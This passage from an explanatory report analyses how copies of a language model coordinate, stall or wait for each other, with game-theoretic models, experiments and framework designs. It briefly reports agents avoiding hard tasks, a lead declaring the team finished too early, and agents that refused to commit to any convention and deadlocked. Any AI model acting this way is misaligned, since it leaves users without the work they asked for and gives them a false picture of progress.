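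Labeling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference by itself. At temperature zero, no pair with ordinary prompts finished the competitive version, with or without the labels. Both instances chose the same obvious ball, saw that they had collided, and changed their choices in the same way. The labels did not specify which balls belonged to which instance.

Raising the temperature made the instances choose different balls in some steps, but not reliably. If both draw from the same probabilities over eight balls, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. As the balls run out, this limit drops to 5/6, then 3/4, then 1/2. Multiplying these limits gives at most a 27% chance of four steps in a row without a collision. A pair can use its spare steps to recover from some collisions. However, a higher temperature also makes the pair less likely to agree in the cooperative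 version.

In the third method, each instance was asked to predict the other's choice and respond to it. Over 150 runs of each version, this raised success in the competitive version from 41% to 73%, but lowered it in the cooperative version from 97% to 87%. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the instances had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. An instance that chooses the blue ball because it expects its copy to take the red one may overlook that its copy is making the same switch.

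Yuan and colleagues proposed a different method, in which each instance works out from the task how the team should divide the work, then takes the part that matches its label. Pairs using this method finished 99% of competitive runs and every cooperative run. The next table shows how much the pairs' success in competitive runs depended on the label.

| How the instances were described | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
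|---|---|---|---|
| Identically | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| As A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| As Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

So instances needed both a label and a rule for turning it into different actions. The method nearly supplies that rule, because its instructions tell instances to order the targets and divide them by role. The 0.7% is one success in 150 runs, and that success may be due to the small numerical differences that remain between runs at temperature zero.

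Differences in context also helped, but only when the instances had to choose different targets. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order in which one instance saw the list of targets, the success rate of pairs with an ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive version and fell from 97% to 0% in the cooperative one. Each instance was choosing a target near the top of its own list.

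Giving the two instances different ways of reasoning could also help, depending on which instance used which. Two instances with an ordinary prompt finished 41% of competitive runs, and two that predicted each other finished 73%. When the first instance had the ordinary prompt and the second made predictions, the pair finished 97%. With the prompts swapped, it finished only 74%, about the same as two instances that both made predictions. Different players can therefore separate more easily than copies do, but this depends on which player reasons in which way.

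### Telling instances that the other is a copy

Two instances that know they run the same model might use that knowledge to choose a joint policy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play one-round games without messages. The researchers scored each result from −1 for the worst possible total payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium.

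Most models scored above 0 in games that reward matching or cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, most scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Scores were much lower in anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing different actions. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5, which is worse than choosing at random. With two actions and equal payoffs, a score of −0.5 would mean that players chose the same action 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

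The two commercial models did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both anti-coordination games and chicken. Reasoning in the same way can't explain such scores, because identical players without a label can't score above 0 in an anti-coordination game with equal payoffs, whatever probabilities they choose. On the same scale, the best joint policy with independent draws would score 0.1 in the one-round interface example, while an assigned order would score 1.

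The successful models therefore almost certainly used some difference between the instances. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the instances had no player index to break the tie, but also say they queried the instances as "Players 1 and 2". If each instance could see which player it was, a strong model could have used a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action". The weaker models had the same information but apparently didn't use it.

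Every model knew it was playing a copy, so these scores can't show what difference that knowledge made. Ballestero and colleagues told some instances that they faced an identical copy and others that they faced "another person". The instances reasoned quite differently about the other player depending on what they were told, but on average this made little difference to how often they agreed.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the information made things worse. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, but they have never agreed what the light means. She can also pay 5 to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a payoff of 5.

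As Alice, GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when its instructions added that Bob was an identical instance. When it didn't show the animal, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. It behaved as though a copy would naturally understand the signal, but the signal had no consistent meaning for the copy to work out. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat and coordinated well with itself.

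Hayler and colleagues found high failure rates for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in seven of nine coordination tasks. To reduce these failures, the researchers told instances to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, including an assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. Failures fell in five of the nine tasks for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok.

The same instruction could cause a deadlock in the interface example. Either instance could lead, so any assignment of roles could be reversed, and an instance that followed the instruction strictly would never publish. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried the instruction in their collecting task. It helped in the competitive version, but overall success fell from 65% to 53%. They attribute the drop to instances refusing to commit to any convention.

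### A war of attrition between language models

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tested a true war of attrition. Two instances of Gemma 3 12B competed for a prize worth 5 to each. At every step, each could continue or surrender. Waiting reduced a player's payoff by 2 for the first step, 1 for the second, 0.5 for the third and so on. If both were still playing at step 30, the game ended with both surrendering. The players knew each other's payoffs and could exchange messages.

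Before fine-tuning (further training on this kind of task), games tended to end early, but a notable share ended with both players surrendering, especially near the cut-off. After fine-tuning, mutual surrenders disappeared, and one player surrendered while the other won. Huh and Mohapatra give these results in charts without exact rates.

The early endings don't show that the models were unusually quick to give way. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, the chance of surrendering at a step must satisfy

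*p*/(1 − *p*) = (cost of one more step)/5,

assuming that a player can surrender at the start without paying anything. This gives 29% at the first step, 17% at the second and 9% at the third. Someone surrenders within the first two steps in 65% of games, while in 24% both players hold out until the cut-off. Equilibrium players would therefore also produce many early endings and a smaller group of very long games.

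The long games happen because the penalty for waiting another step soon falls to almost nothing. The penalty for an eleventh step is about 0.002, and even a player that waits forever loses at most 4 in total, which is less than the prize. A player that has lasted ten steps therefore has little reason to stop. The game provides little evidence about what instances do when every extra minute carries the same penalty.

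Other parts of the design limit what the experiment can show. When a model's answer was in the wrong format, the software treated it as a decision to continue, so some of the mutual surrenders at the cut-off may have been formatting errors. Each player's instructions also told it to aim for an equilibrium. The fine-tuned players had the same trained weights, and training may have taught them to use their names, Player A and Player B, to decide who gave way.

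### An experiment on waiting for the other copy

None of these studies combines a log that the copies can see, a real gain from moving second and a free choice of when to act. No other published experiment appears to do so, though the interface example could provide one.

Two instances of one model would play that example in rounds through a shared log. Its payoffs would be points, reduced by 10% for every round of waiting. Each instance would receive these payoffs and an instruction to maximize its own points. Fixed payoffs are better than a real coding task because nobody has shown that the second instance to publish does better in real code.

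The basic version would use separate random seeds and no labels. Each of the other versions, or arms, would change one feature. In the table, the first prediction assumes each instance makes its best reply to the other, and the second assumes the two follow the best joint policy. The percentages are each instance's chance of publishing in the first round.

| Arm | Best replies | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
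| Basic version | 8%, then 5.6 rounds of waiting on average | 24%, then 1.4 rounds |
| Leader and follower both earn 3 | 24% | 24% |
| Leader earns 4, follower 2 | 54% | 24% |
| Waiting reduces points by 1% per round | 1% | 9% |
| Two rounds, free waiting, and both must publish by the end | 33% | 50% |
| Same seed and fully deterministic software | Never take different roles | Never take different roles |
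| Numbers 1 and 2, with the rule "1 publishes" | Instance 1 leads at once | Instance 1 leads at once |

The first three arms would be the most informative. Instances that make their best replies should publish much more readily as leading becomes more attractive. Instances with a joint policy should publish equally often in all three, because that policy depends on the average payoff of the two roles, not on the difference between them. An instance that waits out of habit might also ignore the payoffs, but there is no reason to expect its habit to produce a rate of 24%, or that rate to fall to 9% when waiting reduces the payoff by less.

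A further arm would give the instances numbers but no rule. The theory doesn't predict which instance would lead, but the results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that a strong model might often find a rule by itself. Two more arms would both pair copies, but the instances would be told in one that they face a copy and in the other that they face a different model. Under causal decision theory, what they are told shouldn't change the equilibrium rate of 8%, but under functional or evidential decision theory, the rate among instances that believe they face a copy should move towards 24%.

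Distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 24% would take more runs than most of these studies used. Testing 100 pairs per arm would give 200 first-round choices in each, with 95% ranges of roughly 4% to 12% and 18% to 30%. It would be best to test several models, because copies of some may nearly always publish while copies of others nearly always wait, and an average would then describe neither group.

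The experiment would also need a way to recognize a deadlock. In the basic version, the researchers could stop each run after 30 rounds, without telling the instances in advance, and count an empty log as a probable deadlock, because equilibrium players would leave the log empty that long in only 0.7% of runs. This wouldn't work in the arm where waiting loses only 1% per round, because equilibrium players would still have an empty log after 30 rounds in 56% of those runs, compared with 0.3% under the joint policy.

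## How running systems prevent or suffer mutual waiting

Developers rarely leave instances to work out for themselves which goes first. They can appoint a leader, let the first instance to write become the leader, set a time limit, or have each instance wait for a random time. Some of these methods prevent clashes but still give the instances a reason to wait.

### Orchestrators and speaking orders

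An orchestrator is an agent or program that decides what the other agents work on. In the interface example (L = 2, F = 4, B = 0), if an orchestrator tells the storage instance to publish first, the two instances get an average of 3 with no delay. But every other agent then depends on the orchestrator.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor gave its agents separate roles after its equal-ranking agents failed. Planners create tasks, workers complete them without coordinating, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. But an extra agent for checking quality and resolving conflicts created more bottlenecks than it removed.

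A fixed speaking order, in which instances take turns writing in the log, is a weaker device. It prevents ties, but an instance can still pass. In DPBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 often stalled even when the philosophers took turns. If the interface example has no last turn and payoffs shrink by 10% per turn, one equilibrium has each instance publish with probability 0.19 on each of its turns. In that equilibrium, the instances pass about four times on average before one publishes.

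A limit on the number of turns removes this delay, at least for instances that reason backwards from the end. The instance with the last turn must publish then or lose the job, so the other can safely pass every time. Since the instance with the last turn will have to lead anyway, it does best to publish on its first turn. If there are nine turns, the instance that goes first also goes last, so it publishes immediately. If there are ten, it passes and the other instance publishes on the second turn.

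### Locks and claim files

In many systems, whichever instance writes first takes the lead. InfoQ (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had parallel instances of Claude build a C compiler. Each instance worked in its own container and shared code through Git, a version-control system. To claim a task, an instance wrote a text file to a shared folder of current tasks. Git normally rejects updates made from an out-of-date copy of the files, so when two instances claim the same task, the slower one learns that it is already taken.

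According to slides from a UT Austin course, agents can claim tasks with any atomic operation, meaning one that can't succeed for two agents at once. Creating a directory with the task's name is enough, because a second attempt to create it fails. Without an atomic operation, two instances can both read the shared memory, find the task free and write their names at the same moment.

In the interface example, a lock turns a clash into an even chance of leading or following, so B rises from 0 to 3. But neither instance has to reach for the lock, and following still pays more than leading. If each reaches for it with probability *p* per round, the two choices are equally good when

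2 + *p* = 4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(2 + *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.10. The next table compares this with the example of two copies claiming the better of two tasks, where the leader earns 4 and the follower 2. All the figures assume that each instance makes its best reply to the other.

| | Rounds of waiting | Chance of a clash | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an interface, no lock | 5.6 | 4% | 1.84 |
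| Publishing an interface, with a lock | 4.3 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Claiming the better task, no lock | 0.3 | 37% | 1.84 |
| Claiming the better task, with a lock | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A lock therefore solves the problem when both copies want to lead, but does little when both want to follow. Copies with a joint policy would do well in either case, because both would try to take the lock immediately and earn 3 on average.

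Cursor's agents sometimes crashed while holding a lock, or changed the shared file without taking one. Cursor then let agents read freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but Lin reports that the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that none took responsibility for the hard problems. Each agent may have been leaving the hard work to the others. But an agent working alone might also have preferred small changes, and Lin gives no comparison that would show which explanation is right.

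### Timeouts and default actions

A timeout adds a last round, and its default action determines what the instances can gain by holding out. Instances may hold out if the default picks a leader at random, and they may lose the job if the default cancels it.

A default that names the leader works better. Suppose the storage instance must publish if the log is still empty after ten rounds. One round before that, the display instance would wait, because waiting yields 3.6 and publishing yields 2. The storage instance would publish, because publishing yields 2 and waiting yields only 1.8. Reasoning backward from there, as with a limited number of turns, shows that the storage instance publishes in the first round, so the timeout is never reached.

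### Random back-off

Ethernet, a standard for connecting computers, originally had many stations sharing one cable. If two stations sent data at once, the signals collided and both had to send again. If they had always waited the same amount of time before resending, they would have kept colliding, so each waited for a random number of short time slots. The range of possible waits doubled after each collision, up to a limit.

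Here is one possible sequence for two stations.

| Collision | Possible waits, in slots | Station A draws | Station B draws | Chance that the draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0 to 7 | 5 | 3 | 1/8 |

After the third collision, station B sends first. Station A detects that the cable is busy and waits until B has finished. Once two stations have collided, the chance of a second collision is 1/2, of a third 1/8, and of a fourth 1/64. If the number of possible waits had stayed at two, the chance of a fourth would have been 1/8. But having more possible waits makes the stations wait longer. The first station to send waits a quarter of a slot on average when there are two possible waits, and 2.2 slots when there are eight.

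Back-off works well for Ethernet because a collision wastes little time and does no lasting harm. Two instances could use it if they could withdraw clashing interfaces. If both publish at once, withdraw without penalty and then back off as Ethernet does, with one round per slot, each can expect about 2.3, compared with 2.7 if they had first posted random numbers to settle the order.

The two instances need separate random seeds to draw their delays. A program should enforce the delays so that neither instance can wait longer than the delay it drew in order to let the other move first.

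Groups of servers use a similar method to elect a leader. In Raft, a widely used protocol, each server waits for a random time before standing as a candidate, so one usually stands before the others. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Raft's elections to groups of language models. If an election produces no leader, the agents time out and hold another.

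### What frameworks do when nobody acts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature for running several instances as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one instance leads the team and can't hand over the role during the session. The lead names every teammate and creates the tasks. It can assign them, or teammates can claim the next free task using a file lock.

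When a teammate stops, the lead automatically receives its final answer, or the error text if a call failed. A developer can also add a script that runs when a teammate is about to go idle and sends it back to work. The team can still stall because teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Anthropic advises users to check whether the work is done and update the status, or have the lead nudge the teammate. The lead also sometimes starts on tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or decides too early that the team has finished.

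*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other frameworks pass control between agents and limit how long they run.

| Framework | What determines who acts next | What happens if progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | The lead assigns a task, or a teammate claims one | The lead receives a notice when a teammate stops, but a stuck task may need a nudge |
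| LangGraph | Links between steps, set by the developer | The run ends at a limit on steps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The working agent can hand over to another | The run ends with an error at a limit on turns |

Limits on steps or turns catch agents that do too much. An agent that keeps checking an empty log uses up its turns, but one that ends its turn and waits for a message uses none. Two agents waiting for each other's messages could therefore wait forever without reaching the limit, so the developer also needs a limit on elapsed time. A limit must also cover the whole loop because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't stop an outer process that keeps calling that agent.

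A model can also stop to wait for its user rather than for another agent. InfoQ notes that a model may solve part of a long task and then wait for the user to answer a question or give further instructions. Carlini dealt with this by running Claude in a loop that kept it working on a task and then moved it to the next.

### Evidence from projects and failed runs

To find out how often developers leave out such limits, Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 projects for loops that could run forever. Their tool flagged 74 loops. They confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

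Two instances in such a conversation could defer to each other forever, each writing "you decide", which would be mutual waiting even though the log kept growing. Hou and colleagues cite a user's report of an endless loop in CrewAI, another framework, with delegation between agents switched on. But their tool reads code without running it, so the 14 cases show where a conversation could go on forever, not that any did or that the agents were deferring to each other. The scan also excludes failures to make progress that can't be inferred from the code, so it would miss two instances that chose to stay silent.

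Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined what agents wrote in 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended with the group giving a wrong answer. In 186 of them, or about 6%, an agent contributed little or nothing, for example by repeating others, leaving its answer blank or answering "unknown". This happened in 14.7% of the failed debates with seven agents and 4.4% of the rest. The theory of identical volunteers also predicts that agents hold back more in larger groups, but the seven-agent groups included models that the smaller groups lacked, so the difference may not be due to group size.

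These agents couldn't choose to wait, because the standard debate required them all to answer in each round. Answering "unknown" might have been a way to wait, since an agent saw the others' answers before the next round. Overall, 46% of debates contained at least one "unknown", and about half of the agents that answered this way gave a definite answer in the next round.

However, on medical questions, 89% still had no definite answer in the next round, which suggests that most weren't just waiting to see what the others thought. More than a third of all "unknown" answers were blank responses, and Pitre and colleagues think some of these were output errors. They also note that their data don't fully cover agents that work together through shared files or memory, where agents would have to choose between publishing and waiting.

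It is easier to measure the time lost to slow calls. Ruan and colleagues ran three different models together and compared their response times.

| Test | Fastest model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 1.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Questions on many subjects | 2.5 seconds | 45.0 seconds |
| Competition math problems | 5.8 seconds | 370.6 seconds |

If a group of models waits for every answer, each round takes 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest answer. The slowest model changed from round to round, so removing one slow model wouldn't solve this. Ruan and colleagues' system moves on when enough answers agree over successive rounds, and cancels unneeded calls. With three commercial models, this reduced the average time for a school math problem from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds. Across all tests, accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than when the group waited for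 every answer.

None of this waiting came from a preference for moving second. Copies of one model would probably differ less in speed, but one could still be slower because it had a harder task or a busier server.

A timeout meant to prevent deadlock can cause a clash if it is shorter than the slowest calls. If one instance needs six minutes to write an interface and the other may publish its own after five, both interfaces can end up in the log. Instances can reduce this risk by posting a claim before they start. A claim takes little time to write, so its absence is better evidence that nobody has started than the absence of a finished interface.

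An empty log can have several causes, and a developer also needs records of each instance's calls, errors and status to tell them apart.

| Cause of the silence | What the records would show | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A slow call | A call still in progress | Time, or an answer from another instance |
| A fault | An error, a crash or a lock that nobody released | A restart or a released lock |
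| A missed status update | Finished work on a task still marked as in progress | A corrected status |
| A model that has stopped for input | A finished turn, often ending in a question | A new prompt |
| A preference for following | Working instances that read the log and don't publish | An assigned leader |

The studies of running systems can show that stalls occur and how much time they waste, but not that instances wait because each prefers to follow. Even complete records might not show why an instance waits. A working instance that reads the log without publishing may be waiting out of habit or because it was prompted to. Even if it writes in its reasoning about letting the other go first, that alone wouldn't show that the payoffs made it wait.

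A developer could test whether instances wait because they prefer to follow or because their calls fail. For a random half of the jobs, the developer could let leaders revise their interfaces after publishing them, which would make leading better and following worse. Instances that prefer to follow should publish sooner on those jobs, while instances delayed by failed calls should take as long as they do on the other jobs.
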